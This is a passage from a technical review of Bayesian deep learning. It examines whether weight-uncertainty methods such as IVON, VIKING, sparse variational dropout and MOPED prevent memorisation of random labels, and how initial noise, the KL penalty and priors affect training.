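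Full uncertainty can be defended as the correct Bayesian procedure only if the approximation to the posterior is accurate. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives a far closer approximation than a mean-field Gaussian, but even its runs can disagree. Sharma and colleagues re-examined samples that other researchers had produced with this method on 512 specialised processors. Three separate runs agreed on 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images but on fewer than 60% under some kinds of image corruption. Resampling a single run gave over 94% agreement throughout, so the runs had probably explored different parts of the posterior.

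### VIKING's explanation of its gains

Fadel and colleagues proposed VIKING, which changes the shape of the noise instead of the number of noisy weights. It divides all directions in weight space into two groups, those that leave the loss on each training image unchanged and those that alter it, and learns one variance for each group. A single random draw can then move many weights together while barely changing the loss on the training images, which independent noise cannot do.

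On CIFAR-10, a small residual network reached 82.4% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.7% with VIKING. Fadel and colleagues hypothesise that random sampling explores the region around the current weights, while the KL penalty keeps the variances from growing too large. If so, the improvement would come mainly from noise during training, and averaging would be an extra benefit.

The closest test of this hypothesis used LeNet on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. After 20 passes of ordinary training, one version kept its weights fixed and learned only the two variances for another 20 passes. The other learned only the variances for five passes, then trained the means as well for 15. The second version did better, which fits the hypothesis. But its weights also had 15 more passes of training, and the first 20 had used a very low learning rate. Giving a third network 15 more passes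 of ordinary training would have shown how much of the gain came from the noise.

The role of the KL penalty is harder to support. Fadel and colleagues multiplied it by 0.0001 or less in the image-classification experiments and tied the prior's width to one of the two learned variances. They found that VIKING could get stuck if it started from a fully converged ordinary network. They conjecture that such networks sit in sharp minima, where sampled weights perform very differently from the mean weights. Measuring the curvature at those starting points would test this directly.

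The comparison with IVON needs caution because IVON scored 83.5% on CIFAR-10 in these experiments, against 92.7% in Shen and colleagues' tests of a network of about the same size. Differences in data augmentation may explain part of the gap, but Fadel and colleagues tried only learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, whereas Shen and colleagues used 0.2. Fadel and colleagues observed that IVON learned nearly identical variances for all weights. If that also happens in well-tuned networks, most of IVON's benefit could come from a suitable overall noise level, and learning a separate variance for each weight may add little.

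## Do the methods stop memorisation of random labels and small data sets?

Two sparse Bayesian methods gave constant predictions when the training labels were random, while dropout networks memorised the labels. This is only weak evidence that Bayesian training is the stronger regulariser, because the experiments did not test dropout fairly and the sparse methods also have trouble learning real labels. For ordinary Gaussian weights, theory suggests that a full-strength KL penalty should remove the incentive to memorise. Experiments with small or partly mislabelled training sets are encouraging, but the main ones do not compare Gaussian weights with dropout.

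### The random-label test

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks after giving every training image a random label. Each image kept its label throughout training, so a network could memorise it, but no pattern connected the images to their labels. Any training accuracy well above chance therefore comes from memorisation. Accuracy on new images has to stay near chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

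Inception, in the table, is a convolutional design that applies filters of several sizes side by side:

| Network and data | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | None | 100.0% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | None | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | None | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Weight decay | 87.8% | 0.1% |
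| Inception V3, ImageNet | Weight decay and dropout | 91.2% | 0.1% |

Dropout did not prevent memorisation on ImageNet. The network with dropout and weight decay fitted the random labels slightly better than the one with weight decay alone. On CIFAR-10, however, the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues used weight decay. With real labels and weight decay, the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 77.4% test accuracy, compared with 76.1% test accuracy without weight decay. An ordinary frequentist regulariser can therefore prevent a network from fitting random labels without harming its performance on real data.

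A network that memorises random labels may still generalise well when trained on real ones. Without any explicit regulariser, the small Inception network classified 85.8% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly after training on real labels. The random-label test shows how a network behaves when there is no pattern to find, and it may behave differently when there is one.

### Sparse methods and random labels

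Molchanov and colleagues repeated the test with a fully connected network on MNIST and a VGG-like convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With a dropout rate of 0.5 on the fully connected layers, both networks could fit random labels. Sparse variational dropout, which learns a noise level for each weight and removes the noisiest weights, removed every weight, leaving a network that gave the same prediction for every image. A constant prediction is as good as any other in this test, since no classifier can beat chance on new images with random labels.

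However, when Molchanov and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on the random labels and then fine-tuned it with sparse variational dropout, it kept the memorised labels. A network with no weights left would have had a better variational objective, but fine-tuning did not reach that solution. Whether the method prevented memorisation therefore depended on the weights it started from.

This exception matters because the method of Molchanov and colleagues also needed a pretrained start to avoid underfitting on real CIFAR-10 labels. The pretrained procedure that worked on real images therefore resembles the one that preserved memorised labels, and training without pretraining resisted memorisation but also had trouble learning real patterns. They suggested that the method might penalise memorisation and favour generalisation, but said that this needed more thorough investigation.

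Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise*, found a similar result for whole neurons and filters. Their method multiplies each unit's output by random noise, learns the distribution of that noise, and removes units whose noise is large compared with their average signal. When the labels were random, the method removed every neuron from a LeNet-5 on MNIST and from a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10, while the same networks still overfitted with dropout.

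This method is closer to dropout with a learned noise level than to Bayes by Backprop, because it puts neither a distribution nor a KL penalty on the weights. When Neklyudov and colleagues averaged predictions over the learned noise, accuracy barely improved, so little noise probably remained after training on real data.

### Does this make Bayesian regularisation stronger?

The experiments do not support the broad conclusion that "Bayesian regularization is more powerful than other popular regularization techniques", which Neklyudov and colleagues said their result further confirmed.

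Molchanov and colleagues tested their dropout baseline at a single rate. On CIFAR-10 they applied it only to the two fully connected layers, so no noise limited memorisation in the 13 convolutional layers. Sparse variational dropout normally adds noise to all the layers. A fairer comparison would also put dropout in the convolutional layers and try several rates.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, came much closer to a fair test of dropout. They trained separate convolutional networks on real and random CIFAR-10 labels, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. They also tested several other regularisers this way, including weight decay and Gaussian noise on the inputs or hidden units. A good regulariser should reduce memorisation of random labels without hurting generalisation on real ones, so for each setting they compared training accuracy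 on random labels with validation accuracy on real labels.

Arpit and colleagues found that dropout slowed memorisation best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds images altered to mislead the network. They concluded that a well-tuned regulariser can greatly slow memorisation without much effect on learning from real data. They did not test learned weight noise, so their results don't show whether dropout works better than Bayes by Backprop. But the results do show that failure at one dropout rate is weak evidence about dropout in general.

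Their design also avoids rewarding underfitting. A program that always answers "cat" would pass the random-label test but be useless as a classifier. Showing that a method regularises better therefore requires running it on both real and random labels, with the same starting procedure and settings.

The sparsity-inducing prior is another complication. Neklyudov and colleagues showed that with an untruncated log-uniform prior, the best solution to their own objective would have unlimited noise and learn nothing, even from real labels. They avoided this collapse by limiting the prior to a finite range, so the collapse does not directly explain their random-label result.

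Their KL penalty probably does not explain it either. The VGG-like network has about 4,700 filters and neurons. With their truncated prior, noise of around 10% adds about 4 nats per unit to the penalty, or roughly 20,000 nats in total. Memorising 50,000 random labels would lower the data loss by up to 115,000 nats. If the network can memorise with that much noise, as seems likely, memorisation gives a better objective value than removing every unit. Training may have removed the units before the network had time to memorise the labels.

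The problem with sparse variational dropout is its improper prior. According to *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), this means that neither standard Bayesian reasoning nor the description-length argument can explain why the method removes weights, and that the model may still overfit.

### What theory implies for Gaussian weights

The description-length argument does apply to ordinary Gaussian weights, because their prior is a proper distribution. With $N$ training images and $K$ classes, there are $K^N$ equally likely random labellings. The prior gives each labelling a probability, and these probabilities add up to one, so only a tiny fraction of labellings can have a probability far above the average. Since the variational objective $F$ is never below $-\log p(D)$, it follows that

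$$\Pr\bigl(F < N\ln K - t\bigr) \leq e^{-t}$$

for any $t > 0$, however one chooses the learned distribution.

On CIFAR-10, $N\ln K$ is $50{,}000 \times 2.303$, or about 115,000 nats. This is also the data loss of a network that gives every class a probability of 10%. A network that memorises random labels can bring its data loss close to zero, but its KL penalty has to be about 115,000 nats or more. The chance that the sum of its data loss and KL penalty is 20 nats or more below $N\ln K$ is less than one in 400 million. Memorising therefore has little advantage over a constant prediction, which needs only a modest KL penalty to keep the output weights small.

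Real labels, unlike random ones, contain patterns. A network can use the same few features to predict many labels, so the reduction in data loss can exceed the KL penalty.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, tested the same idea by multiplying the KL penalty by a factor $\beta$. If memorising $N$ random labels from $K$ classes raises the penalty by at least $\beta N\ln K$ and lowers the training loss by at most $N\ln K$, it can reduce the total loss only when $\beta$ is below about 1. With random CIFAR-10 labels, their small AlexNet switched sharply from overfitting to underfitting as $\beta$ increased, as their theory predicted. With real labels, test accuracy was higher near $\beta = 1$, so a penalty strong enough to stop memorisation still allowed useful learning.

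This is better evidence for the KL penalty than the two pruning experiments, because it covers both real and random labels. However, Achille and Soatto also used a log-uniform prior, and they multiplied the weights by log-normal noise. The agreement with theory is encouraging for Gaussian weights but does not replace testing them directly.

PAC-Bayes bounds give further theoretical support. They limit the test error of a randomly drawn network in terms of its training error and the KL divergence from a prior. Dziugaite (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise such a bound directly. The resulting bounds were informative even for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. Achille and Soatto note that this work used Gaussian distributions for both the prior and the learned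 weights.

These arguments protect against memorisation only if the KL penalty has its full strength and training optimises the objective well. Many large networks are trained with a weaker penalty. For a wide residual network, Ashukha and colleagues multiplied most of the penalty by 0.00001. Even ten nats for each of the network's 36.5 million weights would then add only 3,650 nats to the loss, far less than memorising random labels would remove. Good accuracy on real images with such a weak penalty does not imply that the network resists memorisation.

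### Small training sets

Weight uncertainty should have an advantage on small training sets because its noise can adjust to the amount of data, unlike a fixed dropout rate. With a quarter of the data, the $\sigma$ of the weight in the earlier example would rise from 0.05 to 0.076. With one thirty-second of the data, it would reach 0.096, almost the prior's width of 0.1.

Gal and Ghahramani tested dropout on shrinking subsets of MNIST, using LeNet and a rate of 0.5 throughout. One network had dropout only near the output and made predictions in a single pass. The other had dropout after every layer of weights and averaged ten random passes:

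| Training images | Dropout near the output, single pass | Dropout everywhere, ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | No clear overfitting | No clear overfitting |
| 15,000 | Overfitted | No clear overfitting |
| 1,875 | Overfitted | Overfitted |

Dropout throughout the network helped with 15,000 images but was not enough with 1,875. Gal and Ghahramani blamed the remaining overfitting on dropout's weak approximation to the posterior, and said that such small sets needed other forms of regularisation. A higher dropout rate might have been enough, but they deliberately kept the rate unchanged.

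Both networks used dropout, so the experiment does not show how Gaussian weights would have performed. The networks also differed in both dropout position and prediction method, so the better result at 15,000 images may not come from the extra dropout layers alone.

The comparisons that did include Gaussian or fully Bayesian weights gave mixed results. The Bayesian network of Srivastava and colleagues clearly beat dropout on a small genetics data set, but the network was tiny and did not rely on a mean-field Gaussian. On STL-10, another small data set, the Bayesian AlexNet of Shridhar and colleagues was less accurate than one trained in the ordinary way. Settling the question would require training networks with both methods on nested subsets of the same data and retuning the dropout rate at each size.

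### Partly wrong labels

Partly wrong labels are a more realistic test than completely random ones, because there is still a pattern to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training labels perfectly at every level of corruption. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels and approached 90% only when nearly all were random.

Arpit and colleagues replaced 20% to 80% of the training labels at random and found that validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high. The networks learned the general patterns first and memorised the wrong labels later. Early stopping can therefore limit this memorisation, and so can any method that slows the later stage of training.

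Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain how weight noise might help directly in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*. Label smoothing is a frequentist technique that moves a fixed share of each label's probability to the other classes, which discourages overly certain predictions. Weight noise has a related effect, but the size of the effect varies from image to image.

Take a classifier with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a score $f$ that it converts into a probability $s(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ for class 1. In logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, training with Gaussian weight noise gives the same average gradient for the data loss as training without noise on a label changed by

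$$\epsilon = s(\bar f) - \mathbb{E}[s(f)],$$

where $\bar f$ is the score at the mean weights. Suppose that $\bar f = 1$ and the noise gives the score a variance of 1. The probability at the mean weights is 0.73, but the average probability is 0.70, so $\epsilon$ is about 0.03. If the label is 0, perhaps by mistake, it acts like a label of 0.03, and the push towards the wrong answer is slightly weaker.

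The change is close to zero when the classifier is very confident and larger when an image is ambiguous or its score is very uncertain. For deep networks, the formula is only an approximation, and Yang and colleagues note that the weight noise also affects performance in other ways.

IVON, which learns an ordinary Gaussian distribution over the weights, was tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with deliberately corrupted labels. In one CIFAR-100 test, where each label had a 20% chance of being moved to the next class, IVON was 9.1 points more accurate than the best label smoothing setting and 13.3 points more accurate than the best SAM setting. On Clothing1M, a set of a million web images with naturally occurring label errors, IVON beat label smoothing and was about level with SAM.

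On three corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, IVON did better with learned variances than with any of the fixed variances that Yang and colleagues tried. This supports the idea that the amount of noise should differ from weight to weight, at least when some labels are wrong.

Yang and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 class a different label error rate. At the two highest noise levels, IVON still learned, while label smoothing and SAM stayed at around 10% accuracy, which is chance level. But about a third of the labels were still correct at the lower of these two levels, and ordinary networks in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues learned some of the remaining pattern under comparable corruption. The chance-level accuracy therefore suggests that training failed altogether, so some of IVON's advantage may come from more stable optimisation.

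Yang and colleagues did not include dropout in these comparisons, and one of them, Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan, helped develop IVON. Their results are good evidence that Gaussian weight uncertainty can limit the harm from wrong labels, but dropout with a well-chosen rate might do so too.

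## How much depends on initialisation?

Weight-uncertainty training can fail if the network starts with the wrong amount of noise. In a test of IVON on CIFAR-10, one starting value left accuracy at chance and another gave 92.7%. Too much starting noise did far more damage than too little, which mainly worsened the NLL. Several methods avoid the problem by starting from a trained network or weakening the KL penalty early in training.

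### Noise relative to the weights

An ordinary network starts with small random weights. *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* (2018) gives their variance under Xavier initialisation as $2/(D_{\text{in}}+D_{\text{out}})$, where $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. A three-by-three filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs. If the layer also has 64 output channels, $D_{\text{out}}$ is 576 too, and the weights start with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{576} \approx 0.042$.

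Weight-uncertainty training also needs a starting $\sigma$ for each weight. The means of the weights produce the signal in a unit's output, and random deviations from those means produce the noise. Both depend on the inputs in the same way, so the ratio of noise to signal is $\sigma$ divided by the typical size of a weight. If $\sigma$ equals that size, half of the output's variance is noise. After 20 such layers, ignoring nonlinearities and residual connections, less than a millionth of the variance comes from the means. If $\sigma$ is a tenth of the typical weight size, 82% of the variance still comes from the means after 20 layers.

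Very small initial noise is also a problem, because the network trains almost exactly like an ordinary one until the noise grows, and Bayes by Backprop may take too long to increase it. With the earlier settings of 500 minibatches per pass, a learning rate of 0.01 and plain gradient descent, the KL penalty raises $\rho$ by only about 0.00002 per step when $\sigma$ is tiny. Going from $\rho = -10$, where $\sigma$ is 0.000045, to $\rho = -3$, where it is 0.049, would take at least 350,000 steps, or 700 passes through the data.

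Published advice on the starting noise varies widely. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which builds each weight matrix from two smaller ones, recommends noise of 0.1 or 0.01 times the typical size of their entries, so that it doesn't drown out the signal from the data. One of the rules compared in *Good Initializations of Variational Bayes for Deep Models* sets the variance to $1/D_{\text{in}}$, which makes the noise about as large as the weights. Another starts from a standard Gaussian prior, which makes the KL penalty zero at the start, but in the layer described above the noise would be 24 times the usual size of a weight.

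*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) tested starting training with as much noise as dropout uses. Its method multiplies ordinary weights by random factors, whose standard deviation started either near zero or at $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is here the probability of dropping a unit. Dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.3 correspond to standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.65. Accuracy fell as the starting dropout rate rose, while the NLL stayed roughly the same. The paper recommends starting near zero, although this makes calibration slightly worse.

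### IVON's starting curvature

IVON computes its noise from a running estimate of the loss curvature, $h$, so the user sets the starting noise through the initial value $h_0$. A larger $h_0$ means less noise. Shen and colleagues tried twelve values with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Their settings for this network were $\lambda = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.0002$, which give a starting noise of

$$\sigma_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{50{,}000\,(h_0 + 0.0002)}}.$$

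The table adds this figure to eight of their results:

| $h_0$ | Starting noise $\sigma_0$ | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.89% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
| 0.002 | 0.095 | 43.95% | 1.492 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.74% | 0.448 | 0.102 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 91.72% | 0.278 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.25% | 0.242 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.0063 | 92.71% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.0045 | 92.61% | 0.233 | 0.015 |
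| 5 | 0.0020 | 92.34% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

Most layers of ResNet-20 have 16, 32 or 64 channels, so Xavier initialisation would give their weights a typical size of 0.083, 0.059 or 0.042. At $h_0 = 0.001$ the noise is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the weights, and the network learned nothing. Its NLL equals that of a classifier that gives every class a probability of 10%. It also had the lowest ECE of all, which shows that a useless classifier can be well calibrated.

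At $h_0 = 0.002$, accuracy had a standard deviation of 31 points, so some runs probably trained and others failed. The best value, 0.5, gives noise of about 8% to 15% of the weights' size, close to the larger fraction that *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* recommends.

At $h_0 = 5$, the noise starts at only 2% to 5% of the weights' size. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points from its peak, but the NLL rose from 0.217 to 0.261, close to the 0.256 that IVON scored in the main comparison when it used only the means of the weights. With so little noise, the sampled networks are nearly identical, and averaging them adds almost nothing.

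IVON's lead over dropout therefore depends on $h_0$. Monte Carlo dropout reached 91.85% accuracy and an NLL of 0.242 on the same network. IVON was more accurate at every tested $h_0$ from 0.1 to 5, but its NLL was clearly lower only between about 0.2 and 1. At 0.05 or below, dropout did better on both measures. The comparison in which IVON beat dropout used 0.5, the best of the twelve values.

Noise may not cause all the damage at small $h_0$, because $h$ also controls the step size. An optional correction multiplies the learning rate by $h_0+\delta$ so the first steps are the intended size. With that correction and $h_0 = 0.001$, the steps would shrink to about 1% of their original size if $h$ rose to 0.1.

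The best $h_0$ also depends on the amount of data, since $\sigma_0$ depends on $\lambda$. Shen and colleagues used $h_0 = 0.05$ for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. This value gave too much noise on CIFAR-10, but with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images it gives a starting noise of only 0.004.

### How much of the starting value remains

With the published setting of $\beta_2 = 1 - 10^{-5}$, each step of IVON keeps 99.999% of the old curvature estimate. A minibatch of 50 images means 1,000 steps per pass, and 200 passes make 200,000 steps. At the end of training, the weight of $h_0$ in the running average is

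$$(1-10^{-5})^{200{,}000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 0.14.$$

This is a calculation from the published settings, not a measurement, and it omits the small correction term in the update. By the same calculation, $h_0$ still has 90% of the weight after 10 passes, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. For roughly the first third of training, the user's choice of $h_0$ therefore has more weight in the average than the estimates from the data.

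The remaining 14% limits how noisy a weight can become. If the loss is flat along some weight, its curvature estimates average zero, and under the variational objective its noise should widen to the prior's standard deviation, which is $1/\sqrt{\lambda\delta} = 0.32$ with these settings. But if $h_0 = 0.5$, the running average only falls to 0.068, and $\sigma$ only rises from 0.0063 to 0.017, about one-eighteenth of the prior's standard deviation.

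With $h_0 = 5$, the same flat weight would end with noise of 0.0054, which is less than the better setting starts with. Weights with steep curvature are less restricted, because large estimates can quickly raise $h$ and reduce the noise.

IVON's variances are therefore partly learned and partly chosen, at least in these CIFAR-10 runs. This may help explain the nearly identical variances that Fadel and colleagues observed, although their settings differed. The learned part can still be useful, as it was in Yang and colleagues' tests with wrong labels.

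### The starting noise in the original convolutional experiments

Shridhar, Laumann and Liwicki (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*, listed the initial variance of the approximate posterior, $\alpha\mu^2$, as −10. Their *Comprehensive guide* gives the same value. A variance can't be negative, so the number must refer to some transformed quantity:

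| What −10 could mean | Starting noise |
|---|---|
| The logarithm of the variance | $\sigma = 0.0067$ |
| $\rho$, with $\sigma = \log(1+\exp(\rho))$ | $\sigma = 0.000045$ |
| The logarithm of $\alpha$ | $\sigma$ is 0.67% of the weight |

The last two have some support, because the guide defines $\sigma$ through $\rho$ and both papers state that the networks learned $\log\alpha$. The choice matters because the first value is close to IVON's best setting, while the second would make early training practically frequentist.

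The descriptions in the text don't settle the matter, because they conflict with one another:

- In the softplus paper, Shridhar and colleagues started the approximate posterior as standard Gaussians and drew the frequentist weights from a standard Gaussian too. They called the two initialisations equivalent.
- In the guide's account of its method, Shridhar and colleagues set the means to 0 and chose the variances at random. They described a variance that began large and gradually decreased.
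- In the guide's results, the approximate posterior started as uniform distributions. They blamed this for the Bayesian networks' low accuracy in the first few passes.
- In the guide's conclusion, the starting mean was 0 and the standard deviation 1. They added that a very small standard deviation seemed to work equally well and trained faster.

Means of exactly 0 are hard to reconcile with a variance of $\alpha\mu^2$, because the noise would also be zero. The guide plots the standard deviation of one randomly chosen weight, which falls over 100 passes and keeps falling after LeNet-5 reaches 99% accuracy on MNIST. A large starting standard deviation explains this better than a tiny one, because the KL penalty normally makes tiny noise grow.

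The amount of noise at initialisation matters for the claim that Bayesian training replaced dropout. Tiny noise would suggest that weight decay contributed to the lower training accuracy, and large noise would suggest that slow training did.

### Starting from a trained network

*Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo, 2019) proposes MOPED, which avoids random starting weights. It first trains an ordinary network, then uses each trained weight $w$ as both the starting mean and the centre of a prior with variance 1. The starting noise is a chosen fraction of the weight's size, $\sigma = \delta|w|$, where $\delta$ is unrelated to IVON's weight decay. With $\delta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.1 gets noise of 0.01. MOPED therefore starts with noise proportional to each weight, as in Gaussian dropout, but can then adjust the noise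 for each weight separately.

The table compares ordinary training with mean-field training from a random start and from MOPED:

| Network and data | Ordinary | Random start | MOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| VGG, retina photographs | 84.2% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| VGGish, urban sounds | 81.7% | 14.3% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-101 C3D, videos | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |

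On CIFAR-10, starting from trained weights recovered three to four points that a random start lost. The two largest networks, with 144 and 171 million parameters, failed almost completely from a random start. Size alone doesn't explain every failure, because the VGG network had 21 million parameters and trained well either way. MOPED's small leads over ordinary training are weaker evidence, because MOPED had a second round of training and averaged 40 sampled networks.

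MOPED changes both the prior and the starting point, but the starting point probably matters much more. For the weight of 0.1 above, the initial KL penalty is 4.105 nats with the prior centred on the weight and 4.110 nats with the same prior centred on zero. The prior has a variance of 1, so moving its centre by 0.1 hardly changes the penalty.

The size of this penalty also suggests that the networks stayed close to their starting point. For ResNet-20 it is about 22 nats per training image, which, as with WRN-28-10, is far more than better predictions could offset. Krishnan and colleagues report using the full KL penalty, so a much noisier and less accurate network would probably have achieved a better value of the training objective. If so, MOPED worked because training stopped before it reached such a network.

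Dropout is among the baselines in a more recent test. Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, centred the prior on publicly available pretrained weights, then trained on four small image collections. The proposed method fits a Gaussian by matching the gradient of its log density to that of the posterior, instead of minimising the usual variational objective. These are the test errors for ResNet-101, with the NLL in brackets:

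| Data | Ordinary | Monte Carlo dropout | Usual variational training | Score-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 9.64% | 9.48% (0.316) | 9.13% (0.310) | 9.11% (0.299) |
| Flowers | 15.02% | 14.03% (0.550) | 12.68% (0.510) | 12.04% (0.468) |
| Aircraft | 48.01% | 45.97% (1.761) | 45.42% (1.808) | 44.20% (1.728) |
| Textures | 38.21% | 35.89% (1.364) | 35.04% (1.659) | 34.49% (1.400) |

Both forms of weight uncertainty had lower errors than dropout on all four data sets, and also with a Vision Transformer, a non-convolutional network with 305 million parameters. Some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The NLL results are less consistent. Across the eight combinations of network and data set, the score-based method beat dropout in six and the usual variational training beat it in five.

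This is encouraging evidence for weight uncertainty when fine-tuning on small data sets, but Kim reports neither a dropout rate nor a search for one. Kim also multiplied the data loss by a million, which makes the posterior extremely narrow. The networks could not move far from their good initial weights, so we can infer little from the results about training from scratch.

Trained starting weights don't always help, as the tests of VIKING and of sparse variational dropout on random labels showed.

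### Introducing the KL penalty gradually

KL warm-up gives a network some of the benefits of pretraining within a single run. Training starts with the KL penalty multiplied by a small factor $\beta$, often zero, and then raises $\beta$ to 1. Krishnan and colleagues describe an earlier version for variational autoencoders that raised $\beta$ linearly over a set number of passes through the training data. Osawa and colleagues used a similar schedule for VOGN.

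With the penalty multiplied by $\beta$, the best noise for a weight with curvature $C$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{C}{\beta} + \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

For the earlier example weight, with a curvature of 300 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the best $\sigma$ is 0.006 at $\beta = 0.01$, 0.018 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.05 at $\beta = 1$. Raising $\beta$ during training therefore lets the network learn useful features while there is little noise, then adapt as the noise grows, but only if $\sigma$ also starts small. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* combines a small initial $\sigma$ with a rising $\beta$ so that early training resembles that of an ordinary network.

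Shridhar and colleagues did almost the reverse within each pass through the data. They used the uneven weighting from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, which put nearly the whole penalty on the first ten minibatches. Each pass therefore began with a strong pull towards the prior, including the first pass, before the network had learned anything.

If $\beta$ ends at 1, warm-up changes the path of training but not its final objective. Changing the path may not be enough for very wide networks. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) reports that, in experiments on regression networks with one hidden layer, very small starting variances and pretrained means had little effect on the overall results. When the best solution under the full KL penalty does not depend on the data, a good starting point helps only if training stops before reaching that solution.

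## How much depends on the prior and the weight given to it?

Every weight in a mean-field network adds to the KL penalty, so in a large network the penalty can exceed the most the network could gain by fitting the data. Methods that succeed on such networks usually weaken the penalty or stop training before it takes full effect. Sampling the posterior much more accurately on CIFAR-10 works well with an ordinary Gaussian prior and needs neither adjustment. This suggests that the mean-field approximation causes much of the trouble.

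### The penalty summed over a network

The example weight, with a mean of 0.1, noise of 0.05 and a prior of width 0.1, adds 0.82 nats to the objective. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and if each added that much, the total would be about 9 million nats. A network that guesses uniformly has a data loss of only about 115,000 nats over the CIFAR-10 training images, so perfect predictions could lower the objective by at most that much, far less than the weights would add.

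Uniform guessing incurs only a small weight penalty. All the weights before the last layer can return to the prior, which reduces their penalty to zero. The last layer has 5,120 weights connecting 512 features to ten classes. If these weights have means of zero and noise a tenth as wide as the prior, each adds 1.81 nats to the penalty, for a total of about 9,300. With features of a typical size of 1, the class scores then vary by only about 0.2, so the predictions are nearly uniform. The whole objective is about 125,000 nats.

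To do better than guessing on the training objective, a trained network would need an average penalty of about 0.01 nats per weight or less. A weight with a mean of zero reaches that limit when its noise is 10% narrower than the prior. The network could also meet the limit if 1% of the weights, about 140,000, had a penalty of 0.82 nats each and the rest stayed at the prior, but the rest would then keep adding noise to the signals. The objective can therefore favour a network that underfits, with most of its weights carrying no information about the images.

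Heek (2018), in *Well-Calibrated Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that with Bayes by Backprop the KL penalty was typically at least ten times as large as the data loss, and that training tended to produce too much noise and clearly underconfident predictions. Variational methods are more often thought to be overconfident, because a Gaussian that covers only one region of the posterior should underestimate uncertainty. Heek also found that the outcome depended strongly on the prior and the starting variances.

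### Why IVON still trains

Shen and colleagues trained the 272,000 weights of ResNet-20 with the full KL penalty and a prior standard deviation of about 0.316. With $h_0 = 0.5$, the noise starts at a fiftieth of that width, so each weight costs about

$$\ln 50 - \tfrac12 \approx 3.4 \text{ nats},$$

plus a little for its mean. The total is about 930,000 nats, eight times the data loss of a network that guesses.

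The penalty remains large throughout training. Even a weight along which the loss is flat ends with noise of only about 0.017. Each such weight adds 2.4 nats to the penalty, so 272,000 of them add about 660,000. To match the objective of a network that guesses, the average penalty per weight would have to fall to 0.42 nats, which a weight with a mean of zero reaches at a noise of about 0.14. But when IVON started with noise of 0.129, the network learned nothing. By this calculation, the network that reached 92.7% accuracy does worse on its own training objective than a network that ignores the images.

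Training succeeds anyway because gradient descent does not involve comparing those two networks. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the term $\ln(s/\sigma)$, which acts only on the noise. The penalty affects the means only through weight decay, which was the same as for SGD. The means can therefore learn much as they would in an ordinary network, and the noise grows too slowly to ruin them within 200 passes.

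With the same settings on ResNet-18, IVON still classified 94.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, although the penalty starts at about 37 million nats, or 750 per training image. On ResNet-20, Bayes by Backprop also used the full penalty and started from the same noise as IVON. It reached 91.1% accuracy, probably because its noise also changed slowly.

### Overpruning and very wide networks

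A network can lower its penalty by switching off whole units. A unit with 576 incoming weights and ten outgoing ones, each adding 0.82 nats, contributes about 480 nats to the penalty. If the outgoing weights shrink to zero with noise a tenth as wide as the prior, they contribute 18 nats together. The incoming weights can then return to the prior, where they add nothing to the penalty, because the unit hardly affects anything downstream. Keeping the unit active lowers the total loss only if it reduces the data loss by more than about 460 nats.

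A good regulariser should remove useless units, but the penalty can remove useful ones too. Trippe and Turner (2018) examined this problem in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. According to the summary in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, they found that overpruning gets worse as the network gains more surplus weights, and that simpler models that do not allow pruning often perform better. This is a drawback in deep learning, where surplus weights usually help.

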